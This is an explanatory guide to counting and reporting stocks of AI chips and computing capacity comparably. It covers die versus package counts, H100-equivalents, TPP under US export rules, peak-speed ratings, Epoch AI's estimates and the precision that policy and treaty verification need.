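# How to count and report AI chips and computing capacity comparably

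## What is an AI compute stock, and why count it?

An AI compute stock is the computing capacity, in the form of specialised chips, that exists or that some party holds on a stated date. "Compute" is short for computing power, and the party may be an AI developer such as OpenAI, a cloud company such as Microsoft, or a country. Developers need compute to run experiments, train models, and run the finished models for users (inference). In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100, the chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Holdings are hard to compare because one company reports a number of chips, another gigawatts of electric power, and another dollars.

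### From chip to data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), a type of chip first developed for rendering images. Google designs the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use "AI chip" only for high-end chips meant for data centres, which excludes a gaming card in a home computer even if its owner runs AI models on it.

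Chips work in groups. A typical H100-generation server holds eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and network parts. Nvidia's later Blackwell generation ships mostly in whole racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the standard rack, the NVL72, as a cabinet a little over two metres tall holding 72 GPUs. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack commonly draws in a non-AI data centre. Many racks wired together form a cluster, and the data centre is the building or group of buildings that supplies them with power and cooling.

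A cluster may span several sites. Sastry and colleagues call any compute that works as a single system a cluster, even if its parts are in different places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats dispersed chips as one cluster, provided that a single entity controls them. One site may also house clusters for several customers, so a count by cluster can differ from a count by building even when both are correct.

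### Capacity and operations

Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which is roughly the number of additions and multiplications it can perform in one second. Manufacturers publish each chip's peak speed, and the usual way to measure total capacity is to add up these peaks. For example, *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) measures national capacity by the peak performance of the machines on Top500, a list of supercomputers. This total is a stock, while the computation the hardware performs over a period is a flow, measured in operations (FLOP, without the "/s"). The difference is the same as that between a power station's capacity in megawatts and the megawatt-hours it supplies in a year.

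GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gives convenient numbers for an example. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, at about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. Suppose that the chips achieve 40% of their peak (the utilisation, here simply an assumption) for a month of 30 days:

- Stock: 25,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- Seconds in the month: 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁶
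- Operations in the month: 7.5 × 10¹⁸ × 2.6 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so the GPT-4 cluster would need more than five years to train it. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data centre in Texas, which Epoch estimates at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, would need about a week at the same utilisation.

The conversion does not work in reverse, because different numbers of chips can produce the same published operation count. Those 25,000 A100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks, and a tenth as many could complete it in a little over a year. The flow is also ambiguous, because chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and then recompute them, and a declared total may leave out the repeated operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the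 example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Some writers use "flow" differently. *Tracking compute stocks and flows*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses it to mean the transfer of chips from one holder to another. "Arrivals" and "departures" are less ambiguous words for these transfers.

### What a count is for

Chips are the easiest input to AI for an outsider to count. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while a chip is a physical object in one place. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for governing AI through compute on this difference. They add that large clusters are easy to detect, that whoever controls the hardware can keep others from using it, and that a few firms dominate key steps of its manufacture. They also claim that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That seems right for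 a single machine, but much less so for a company that has several kinds of chip, rents some of them and has others still in boxes. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the basic unit, FLOP/s, is becoming an inconsistent measure as chip designs diverge.

People count compute to tell the public who can build what, to apply regulations and export controls, and to verify agreements between states. The acceptable errors are very different for each purpose.

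A rough figure is often enough for public knowledge. The 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, mostly span a factor of about two. That is narrow enough to establish growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and no plausible error would erase a seventeenfold rise. Broad comparisons between countries are also possible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. That share leaves out smuggled chips, but the estimate it cites for smuggling, over 100,000 in 2024, is small compared with a gap of millions. The intervals are too wide to settle close rankings. Epoch's central estimate puts OpenAI slightly ahead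 of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at 1.74 million against 1.58 million, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse.

Regulators can work with a poor estimate of the world total, but they need a definition that two honest accountants would apply with the same result. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the best-known legal thresholds, in the EU AI Act and the US Executive Order 14110 (since revoked), apply to the flow of compute used in training and can trigger reporting and testing. A threshold on the stock must be equally precise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, regulates clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so two eight-GPU H100 servers are just within the limit and one more chip exceeds it. Export controls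 also need clear definitions. A US rule on chip exports depends on whether a sale to China would divert chips from American customers, but according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the rule has no method for deciding that. IFP proposed a method, which requires knowing how many chips sellers hold in inventory and how much production capacity the Chinese orders would use.

Agreements between states need the most accurate counts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which data centre operators declare what their chips have been doing, and inspectors check the declarations, partly by re-running some of the work. The inspectors then compare the total declared work with the most the chips could have done. The agreement is safe if the difference is too small for a forbidden training run. This check fails if the stock is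 understated, because the missing chips could have done anything. If a state declares one million H100s, a 1% error is 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues class thousands of high-end chips running for several months as large-scale use, which an agreement would be meant to catch. They also suggest that the parties might limit verification to hundreds of thousands of chips, in which case a count accurate to within a few per cent would probably be enough. An estimate that could be off by a factor of two would be too inaccurate in either case.

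Accurate reports on declared sites are also not enough, since a state could keep other sites hidden. Before counting, the parties also have to agree on what to count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security devices for AI chips, lists which chips are relevant to AI, whether consumer GPUs should be exempt and what makes a building a "data center" as open questions whose answers depend on the aims of the agreement.

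### Who counts now

An international register of AI chips has been proposed but does not yet exist, and most public totals come from researchers. The most extensive are from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In January 2026 it published an estimate of chips sold, in April one of chips owned, and in September one of chips used. It estimates these separately because the company that buys a chip is often not the one that trains models on it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Google owns far more than its own laboratory uses. The sales estimate covers how much compute exists, the ownership estimate covers who controls it, and the usage estimate covers who uses it.

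Developers and chip makers seldom publish exact numbers, so Epoch infers them from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. OpenAI is the only leading lab to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported that capacity as electric power, at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

The three estimates are consistent once we account for their different dates. Epoch AI estimated in April that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million. The January release put the total at "more than 15 million". The difference probably reflects later deliveries, and dividing Google's April figure by the January total would give a third instead of a quarter. The central estimates for the compute used by the five frontier developers in the usage data (OpenAI,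 Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly three-tenths of the 20 million. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers and the big technology companies' recommendation and search systems.

Other researchers add up the hardware at individual sites, which shows where the chips are but misses most of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted cluster by cluster and covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a survey that used satellite images and building permits to find about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 13 large American data centres, about 15% of what chip makers had delivered by late 2025.

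### The missing standard

All these counters had to write their own rules because there was no standard for counting a stock of compute. In an article probably from 2022, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wrote that there was "no generally accepted standard for compute accounting". It contrasted compute with money, where a firm can combine accounts from several banks under one set of accounting principles, and called on the standards bodies NIST, ISO and IEEE to convene the industry. CSET was mainly concerned with the flow of compute, meaning how much each project or division uses.

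As of October 2026, there still seems to be no standard for counting AI compute. Existing standards cover related subjects. IEEE (2022) has one for benchmarking the performance of AI servers and clusters, which covers how fast a machine runs but not how many a company holds. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (2026) is about getting more training out of given hardware. Carbon accounting has attracted more effort, but *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) reports that more than a dozen working groups claim to be developing standards for AI emissions and that none has achieved wide adoption. The term "AI compute" also has no settled definition. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Standardization AI Sustainability* uses it to include software infrastructure, which a count of chips would leave out.

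Without a standard, anyone reporting a total has to explain which chips it covers, what unit it uses, what status the chips are in, who holds them, what date it applies to, and how certain it is. These details explain why two of Epoch's figures for Google differ by a factor of three.

| | Google as owner | Google DeepMind as user |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about 5 million | about 1.6 million |
| Which chips? | mostly Google's own TPUs | presumably a share of the same fleet |
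| In what unit? | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents |
| In what status? | delivered, perhaps not yet running | available to the laboratory |
| Held by whom? | the whole company, including what it rents out | the laboratory alone |
| At what date? | end of 2025 | end of 2025 |
| How surely? (90% interval) | 3.1–4.5 million for the TPUs | 1.0–2.5 million |

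## What counts as one chip?

The word "chip" can mean a piece of silicon or the larger part that a customer buys, and Nvidia has used "GPU" for both. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. By the older way of counting, it had shipped 3 million. A count also needs a rule for which processors to include, because many can run AI models and few people would count them all.

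### From die to rack

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package holds one or more dies together with their memory, and it is what most people mean by a GPU or an AI chip. An H100 package has one computing die, while a Blackwell package has two. Nvidia also sells a "superchip", a board that joins GPU packages to an ordinary processor (CPU). The one for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, carries one CPU and two GPUs of two dies each, according to TrendForce (2025). A full rack of this hardware gives five different counts:

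| Unit | What it contains | Number in one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 18 compute trays and their network switches | 1 |
| Compute tray (a server) | two superchips | 18 |
| Superchip | one CPU and two GPU packages | 36 |
| Package | two computing dies and their memory | 72 |
| Computing die | one piece of silicon | 144 |

Companies announce hardware in the larger units. NVIDIA (2026) expects Microsoft's Fairwater data centres to grow to "hundreds of thousands" of Vera Rubin superchips, or twice as many GPU packages. Servers are harder to convert because their size varies. A tray in the rack described above holds four GPUs, while Nvidia's other Rubin server board links eight.

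Counting dies also causes problems. A Rubin package contains two compute dies and two smaller dies for input and output, so a die count has to specify which dies it includes. Makers also divide their silicon differently. AMD spreads the computing part of its MI300X over eight small dies, and Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) joked in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that AMD could therefore advertise a server with eight of these GPUs as having 64 GPUs.

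### Six million Blackwells or three million?

Huang introduced die counting in March 2025. In Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, a transcript of the speech, he says that calling a Blackwell chip one GPU "was wrong" and that each die will count as a GPU from then on. He explains that the old usage made the names of Nvidia's racks confusing, because they depend on how many GPUs the NVLink network connects, and that the way Nvidia packages its dies could change. Die counting has some merit because the number of dies follows the amount of silicon more closely than the number of packages does, at least within Nvidia's own products. Nvidia makes its computing dies about as large as the manufacturing process allows, and it put one in each Hopper package (the H100's generation) and two in each Blackwell package. In March 2025 it planned four for Rubin Ultra.

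He also said that he would not go back and change the count for Blackwell, but in October he did. In the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October*, he gave figures of 6 million Blackwells shipped so far and 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs through 2026, compared with 4 million Hoppers over that generation's lifetime. All three figures exclude China. He mentioned that each Blackwell has two GPUs "in one large package", and Epoch AI found a similar note in small print on his slide. The comparison with Hopper therefore depends on whether dies or packages are counted. Blackwell shipments were already 50% above Hopper's total in dies, but 25% below it in packages. The 20 million would be five times Hopper's total in dies and two and a half times in packages.

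Nvidia's revenue is also too low for the 6 million to be packages. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns at least $33,000 for each Blackwell package in its usual rack systems, so 6 million would have brought in about $200 billion. Nvidia's revenue from all AI computing hardware and related software was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, and Blackwell had brought in only about $11 billion in the quarter before that. Epoch's model divides revenue by price and gives 2.54 million packages, about 15% below the 3 million that Huang's figure implies.

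CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) repeated the 6 million and the 20 million as GPUs, without the small print about dies. Published speeds for Blackwell normally apply to the package, so multiplying 6 million by the speed of one B200 (a Blackwell model) gives twice the true capacity. The same mistake can double an estimate of racks. In the same October speech, Huang said that an NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs, this time counting packages. Dividing 6 million by 72 gives about 83,000 racks, but the chips would fill at most 42,000.

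Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages in its product names. It had named the first Rubin rack NVL144, after its number of dies, but changed the name to NVL72 in January 2026. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said the company wanted to be consistent with Blackwell (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server*, 2026). Two months later, Nvidia gave the old names to different machines, described in *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026).

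| Name | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | one rack of 72 Blackwell packages | one rack of 72 packages, Blackwell or later |
| NVL144 | one rack of 72 Rubin packages | one rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages |
| NVL576 | one rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages | eight racks with 576 Rubin Ultra packages in total |

An order for 100 "NVL144" racks could mean 7,200 or 14,400 packages, depending on its date. The October sales figures still need to be halved before they can be compared with counts that use the new names.

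Packages are the better unit for a public total because prices, power ratings and published speeds usually refer to them, and the unit works for every maker. But packages also vary in how much hardware they contain. In March 2025, Nvidia was planning a single-die B300, to be sold sixteen to a server. Patel and colleagues point out that each would be half of the normal two-die B300. Sixteen would therefore hold as many computing dies as eight normal ones.

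A chip count should therefore include the exact model, and sometimes the variant. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell GPUs in combined CPU-and-GPU systems are rated 10% faster than the same GPUs sold alone. The gap is wider for Huawei's Ascend 910B, whose published speeds range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

### Which processors to include

A company's chip count can depend on which products are included. The annual report of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, gives 117,436 units sold in 2025 across all product lines. Some were small chips for edge devices, which run AI locally instead of in a data centre. Epoch AI estimated roughly 7,200 of these by dividing the edge division's revenue by an assumed price of about 470 yuan. That leaves about 110,200 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data-centre chip, at nearly 59,000 yuan each.

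The edge chips made up about 36% of Cambricon's units in 2024 (13,900 of 38,900) but only 6% in 2025. Cambricon's sales therefore tripled between the two years if we count every chip, and rose by a factor of 4.4 if we count only the Siyuan 590. The larger figure is less certain because Epoch had no direct count of the Siyuan 590 for 2024. It used the company's total production that year, about 25,000 units, and relied on outside estimates of Siyuan shipments that were nearly the same.

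Small in-house chips have a similar effect. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Epoch AI thinks most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power, and leaves them out. Amazon's early Trainium and Inferentia chips are a middle case. Amazon may have deployed from 200,000 to 1 million of them in 2024, each about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. It had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. At the high estimate, the old chips would be around 40% of Amazon's units but less than 20% of its computing power. The choice of which chips to count affects a total in units much more than a total in computing power, because the doubtful chips are mostly weak ones.

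Gaming and workstation GPUs are the largest group that AI chip counts usually exclude. Some AI practitioners use them, but Epoch AI leaves them out, along with Nvidia's chips for cars and robots. Its reasons are that these chips are less suited to large AI workloads and that data-centre products have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years. But revenue understates the number of gaming GPUs, because a gaming card is much cheaper than an H100. A holder that includes them could report a large count while having little capacity for large AI workloads.

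The L40, a weaker GPU from 2023, is harder to dismiss because Nvidia sells it for data centres. Epoch AI lacks information on L40 sales and sets them to zero, so its revenue-based estimate counts the money customers spent on L40s as spending on H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023. At Epoch's average H100 price for that year, this would add some 65,000 to 98,000 nonexistent H100s, or about 2% of Epoch's total for the Hopper generation outside China.

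New designs raise a different problem because they may do only part of the work. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU is meant to speed up some steps of generating text while ordinary GPUs handle the rest. Jon Peddie Research (2026) reports that 256 of them fit in a rack that stands beside the Vera Rubin racks. One rack of each would contain 328 chips, nearly four-fifths of them LPUs. Patel and colleagues give the LPU's speed as 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, roughly 60% of an H100. That speed would be a weak reason to leave the LPU out, since Trainium2 is only slightly faster on paper and everyone counts it. Including the LPU makes it even more important to report model names.

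A count may exclude some chips because of where they or their parts were made, regardless of chip type. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while Epoch AI estimates about 800,000. Epoch suggests that the department may have counted only chips made in China without imported parts.

### A named list or a performance threshold?

Someone counting AI chips can decide which ones to include by listing models or by setting a minimum speed. US export controls are a good test of both methods because Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to stay within the limits. It sold the A800 and H800 in China until the US banned them in October 2023, and began shipping a weaker chip, the H20, in February 2024. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion.

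A list from the end of 2023 would not have included the H20, so a count for China would have missed all of these chips until someone updated the list. This is easy to fix by adding the model and recalculating the earlier totals. Epoch AI did this with Cambricon, which is absent from the early methodology in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) but present in the current one. At Epoch's conversion rate, Cambricon's 2025 sales add about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of its estimate for Huawei that year. Epoch's totals for China differ before and after the change, so people using them need to know which version of the list applies.

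A threshold covers new chips automatically, but it excludes a chip just below it, however many the maker sells. Suppose a count includes every chip with a total processing performance (TPP, a speed measure from US export rules) of at least 4,800, a threshold those rules have used. The H20, at 2,368, is well below it. Epoch AI, drawing on press coverage of a report by the brokerage Bernstein, lists Huawei's 910B at 5,120 and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 4,493. The count would then include the 910B but leave out Cambricon's entire data-centre output, even though the Siyuan 590 is only 12% slower.

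Even that result depends on which specification we use. TPP multiplies speed by the bit length of the operation, so the slowest published speed for the 910B gives 280 × 16 = 4,480, which is below the threshold. Another reported speed for the Siyuan 590 gives 345 × 16 = 5,520, which is above it. What we count as one chip also matters, because a maker that sells two dies in separate packages instead of in one package halves the TPP of each package. Lowering the threshold would include the H20, but also more gaming cards and old chips.

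A named list seems clearly better for researchers, since others can reproduce and correct the total. Regulators have a harder task because some holders may want to keep chips out of the count and could deploy an in-house chip model that is not on any list. One solution would be to set a low threshold for which chip models must be listed, then count chips using that list.

A good list of AI chips includes an estimate of how much computing power it leaves out. Epoch AI's list omits Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch thinks the missing chip families together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, based partly on supply-chain evidence and partly on company research that it calls limited. Since the chips on its list come to about 20 million H100-equivalents, the gap could be as large as 2.2 million, which is more than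 Epoch's central estimate for everything OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A gap of that size has little effect on a world total, but it could make a large difference to the figure for a single company that relies on its own chips.

The resulting convention is to count packages, name the exact model of each, and publish a dated list of the models included. Readers can convert "7,200 B200 packages in 100 NVL72 racks" into dies, superchips or computing power, but they can't convert "7,200 GPUs", because it could also mean 3,600 packages with two dies each.

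## How can chips of different kinds be added together?

A list such as "100,000 H100s, 50,000 GB200s and 200,000 Trainium2s" shows exactly what a company holds, but it is hard to compare with another company's list. To get a single total, we have to decide how many H100s a Trainium2 counts as. The usual method is to divide the Trainium2's peak speed by the H100's, using the figures on their makers' data sheets. Makers publish several peak speeds for each chip, so the result depends on which we use, and none of them predicts how fast a chip will run a particular model.

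### The H100-equivalent

Most public totals use the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it from each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations. "8-bit" is the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies, and "dense" means that it performs every multiplication instead of skipping some of the zeros. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, so the formula is:

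H100e = number of chips × (dense 8-bit peak of the chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit peak instead and still divides by 1,979 trillion. For the fleet above, the calculation is:

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| GB200 | 50,000 | 2.53 | 126,500 |
| Trainium2 | 200,000 | 1,299 ÷ 1,979 = 0.656 | 131,300 |
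| Total | 350,000 | | about 358,000 |

The number of chips is close to the number of H100-equivalents only because the fast GB200s happen to make up for the slow Trainium2s. If the company replaced half of its Trainium2s with GB200s, it would still have 350,000 chips, but they would be equivalent to about 545,000 H100s.

The 2.53 applies to one GPU package. Nvidia also uses the name "GB200" for the superchip, which has two packages. If the company meant 50,000 superchips, the original fleet would come to about 484,000 H100e.

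### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, also accounts for bit length. The formula is in the notes to entry 3A090 of the US control list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, revised the entry in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

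MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which data sheets count as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the data sheet. If a chip can work at several precisions, its TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length. The H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, based on its 8-bit speed. At 16 bits it is half as fast, but the numbers are twice as long, so the product is the same.

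The rules also add up the TPP of different chips. Licence applicants calculate an aggregate by adding the TPP of each integrated circuit, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile (checked in August 2026). In a licence exception for small shipments, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined "cumulative TPP" as the total TPP of all eligible chips that one buyer receives in a calendar year. Exporters had to notify the Bureau of any shipment with an aggregate TPP of 3.2 million, which is about 200 H100s.

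If a chip is exactly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, its TPP divided by 15,832 is the same as its H100e. Otherwise the two measures can differ. For example, a chip with a peak of 320 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and no 8-bit mode has these values:

- H100e: 320 ÷ 1,979 = 0.16
- TPP, in H100s: (320 × 16) ÷ 15,832 = 0.32

Both figures are reasonable for some kind of work. If a developer trains a model at 16 bits, an H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, and the other chip is worth 0.32 of an H100. If the model can run at 8 bits, the H100 doubles its speed and the other chip can't, so 0.16 is the better figure. Epoch's formula therefore assumes that 8-bit speed is useful to everyone, while TPP gives a chip the same score for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit operations at half the speed.

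Epoch AI counts Cambricon's Siyuan 590 as 0.26 H100e, based on a reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second. Using the higher of the chip's two possible TPPs, 5,520, would raise that to 0.35, because that TPP is based on a 16-bit speed of about two-thirds of the 8-bit speed instead of half. Cambricon's total would then be about a third higher.

Some writers calculate "H100e" from TPP, so two totals in H100e can follow different rules. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines an H100e as about 15,800 TPP and counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density (TPP divided by die area) of at least 4. These thresholds are meant to include any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. They exclude the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. Epoch's formula counts each H20 as 0.15 H100e, so the roughly 1 million H20s that Nvidia shipped in 2024 add about 150,000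 H100e to Epoch's total but nothing to a total that follows Dean's definition.

### Sparse ratings, 4-bit ratings and exaFLOP/s

Makers usually publish several peak speeds for a chip and tend to advertise the highest. Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply, so a chip can often double its speed by halving the bit length. Nvidia's chips can also double their rated speed through sparsity. If two of every four weights in a model are zero, the chip skips those multiplications, and the sparse rating counts them as if it had done them. A model without this pattern of zeros gains nothing. For the 50,000 GB200s in our example, Nvidia's published speeds give four different totals:

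| Rating | Per GPU package (trillion operations per second) | 50,000 packages (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | 2,500 | 125 |
| Dense 8-bit | 5,000 | 250 |
| Dense 4-bit | 10,000 | 500 |
| Sparse 4-bit | 20,000 | 1,000 |

One exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second. The hardware is the same in every row, and a company could truthfully use any of these numbers in a press release.

Using sparse speeds for both chips doesn't change their ratio, because sparsity doubles both speeds. Using a sparse speed for one and a dense speed for the other makes the ratio wrong. Dividing the GB200's sparse 4-bit speed by the H100's dense 8-bit speed gives 10.1 H100e per package instead of 2.53. The example fleet would then total about 737,000 H100e, more than twice the correct figure, even though only one chip in seven has the wrong rating.

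A total in exaFLOP/s is even easier to misread because the unit contains no reference chip. Suppose a government announces that its country has 100 exaFLOP/s of AI computing capacity, all of it in H100s. At Nvidia's published speeds, that could be:

- about 25,000 chips, at the sparse 8-bit rating
- about 51,000, at the dense 8-bit rating
- about 101,000, at the dense 16-bit rating
- about 1.5 million, at the 64-bit rating

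*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* compares countries using peak performance figures from the Top500 list, which are 64-bit because the list grew out of scientific computing. A national total from this list could therefore differ by a factor of 60 from one based on a chip maker's AI ratings, even for the same machines.

The US legal definition of a supercomputer avoids the problem by stating the number of bits for each threshold. As quoted by the consultancy KPMG, it requires 100 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is a thousandth of an exaFLOP/s) at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, within a limited volume. IFP calculates that a data centre reaches the 32-bit threshold with about 2,700 H20s. Those chips have an 8-bit peak of about 800 petaFLOP/s, so a reader who mistook the 200 petaFLOP/s for an 8-bit figure would place the threshold at a quarter of its true size.

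The US government replaced one index, composite theoretical performance, partly because it gave credit for operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap processors had begun to do many of these operations for multimedia, and the index overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two. The new index, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations at 64 bits or more. It was still in use when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) listed it alongside the newer limits for AI chips.

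In 2006, short-word arithmetic was a distraction for officials who cared about scientific simulations, but most AI computation today uses it. The right precision for an index depends on how people use the machines, so it can change again.

### What a peak speed leaves out

A chip's peak speed is the rate at which it could do arithmetic if it never had to wait. In practice, the chip waits for data from its own memory and from other chips, and its software may not keep all its circuits busy. Two chips with the same peak speed can therefore run at very different speeds in use.

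Memory is the clearest example. The H200 has 141 GB, compared with 80 GB in the H100, and reads it faster, but the two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed, so each counts as one H100e. Nvidia has never reported their sales separately, and Epoch AI groups them together, although at least one analyst expected H200s to make up most Hopper sales from the second half of 2024.

The rating also excludes the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China by slowing the H100's connections to other chips without changing its peak 8-bit performance. An H800 therefore counts as one H100e, even if it spends more of a large training run waiting for data from other chips.

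The H20 is the hardest case for a peak rating, which counts it as 0.15 H100e even though IFP reports that it is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The two figures differ by a factor of eight, but a simplified calculation shows how both can be right.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, a chip has to read all 70 GB from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and the H20 has 4.0.

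| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for one user, as limited by memory | 48 | 57 |
| Tokens per second for all users together, as limited by arithmetic | about 14,100 | about 2,100 |

With a single user, both chips spend nearly all their time reading memory. The H20 is 19% faster, which is probably where IFP's figure comes from. But a chip can read the weights once and use them for many users, so the memory limit rises with each user while the arithmetic limit stays the same. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With several hundred users, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast, which matches the ratio of their peak ratings.

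The example ignores the memory that each conversation takes up. Including it would favour the H20 somewhat, because the H20 has more memory. Still, the H20's value clearly depends on how its owner uses it. Training processes large batches of data at once and is mostly limited by arithmetic, and IFP agrees that the H20 is not particularly fast at training. A million H20s could be worth 150,000 H100s to a developer that trains models and 1.2 million to one that serves a few users at a time with very fast replies.

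Huawei's Ascend 910C has the opposite problem. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for it, so Epoch AI assumes twice the 16-bit speed, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second. That makes each chip worth nearly 0.8 H100e. According to IFP, the 910C reportedly achieves about 60% of an H100's performance at inference. For the 600,000 chips that Epoch estimates for 2025, the possible totals are:

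| Method | Value of 600,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate, with an assumed 8-bit mode | 460,000 H100e |
| The same estimate with no 8-bit mode | about 230,000 H100e |
| Reported inference performance | 360,000 H100s |

Epoch's 90% interval for all Huawei chips that year is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. The interval allows for uncertainty about the number of chips and their published speeds, but not for a missing 8-bit mode or for the difference between rated and achieved performance. Both could take the total below 450,000.

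The 60% figure also calls for caution because it is second-hand and covers only one kind of work. As the H20 shows, a ratio for "inference" means little unless we know the model and the number of users. Weaker software probably explains part of the shortfall, so better software could reduce it without any change to the chips.

A weight for each type of chip could correct the peak for some of these differences, but not all. Adjusted peak performance, for example, multiplies the peak by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others, to reflect how much of the peak they achieved in practice. A weight of about three-quarters would bring the Ascend 910C into line with its reported performance. The H20 would need a weight of one for training and eight for some kinds of inference, so no single weight works for it. The weights would also need revision whenever the software improved.

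Dean assumes that AI developers achieve 40% of peak speed. Applying this discount to every chip reduces all totals by the same proportion, so comparisons between them do not change. Rated peak speed is the better basis for measuring a stock of chips because two people can look it up and get the same answer, as long as they do not treat it as a measure of useful work.

### What happens when the H100s are gone?

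The H100-equivalent can still be used after companies eventually retire their H100s, because its value is fixed at 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Horsepower likewise remained in use after the working horse was gone because engineers had fixed its value. Switching to a newer reference chip would not make totals more accurate. Using the GB200, for example, would divide every total by 2.53 and leave the ratios between them unchanged.

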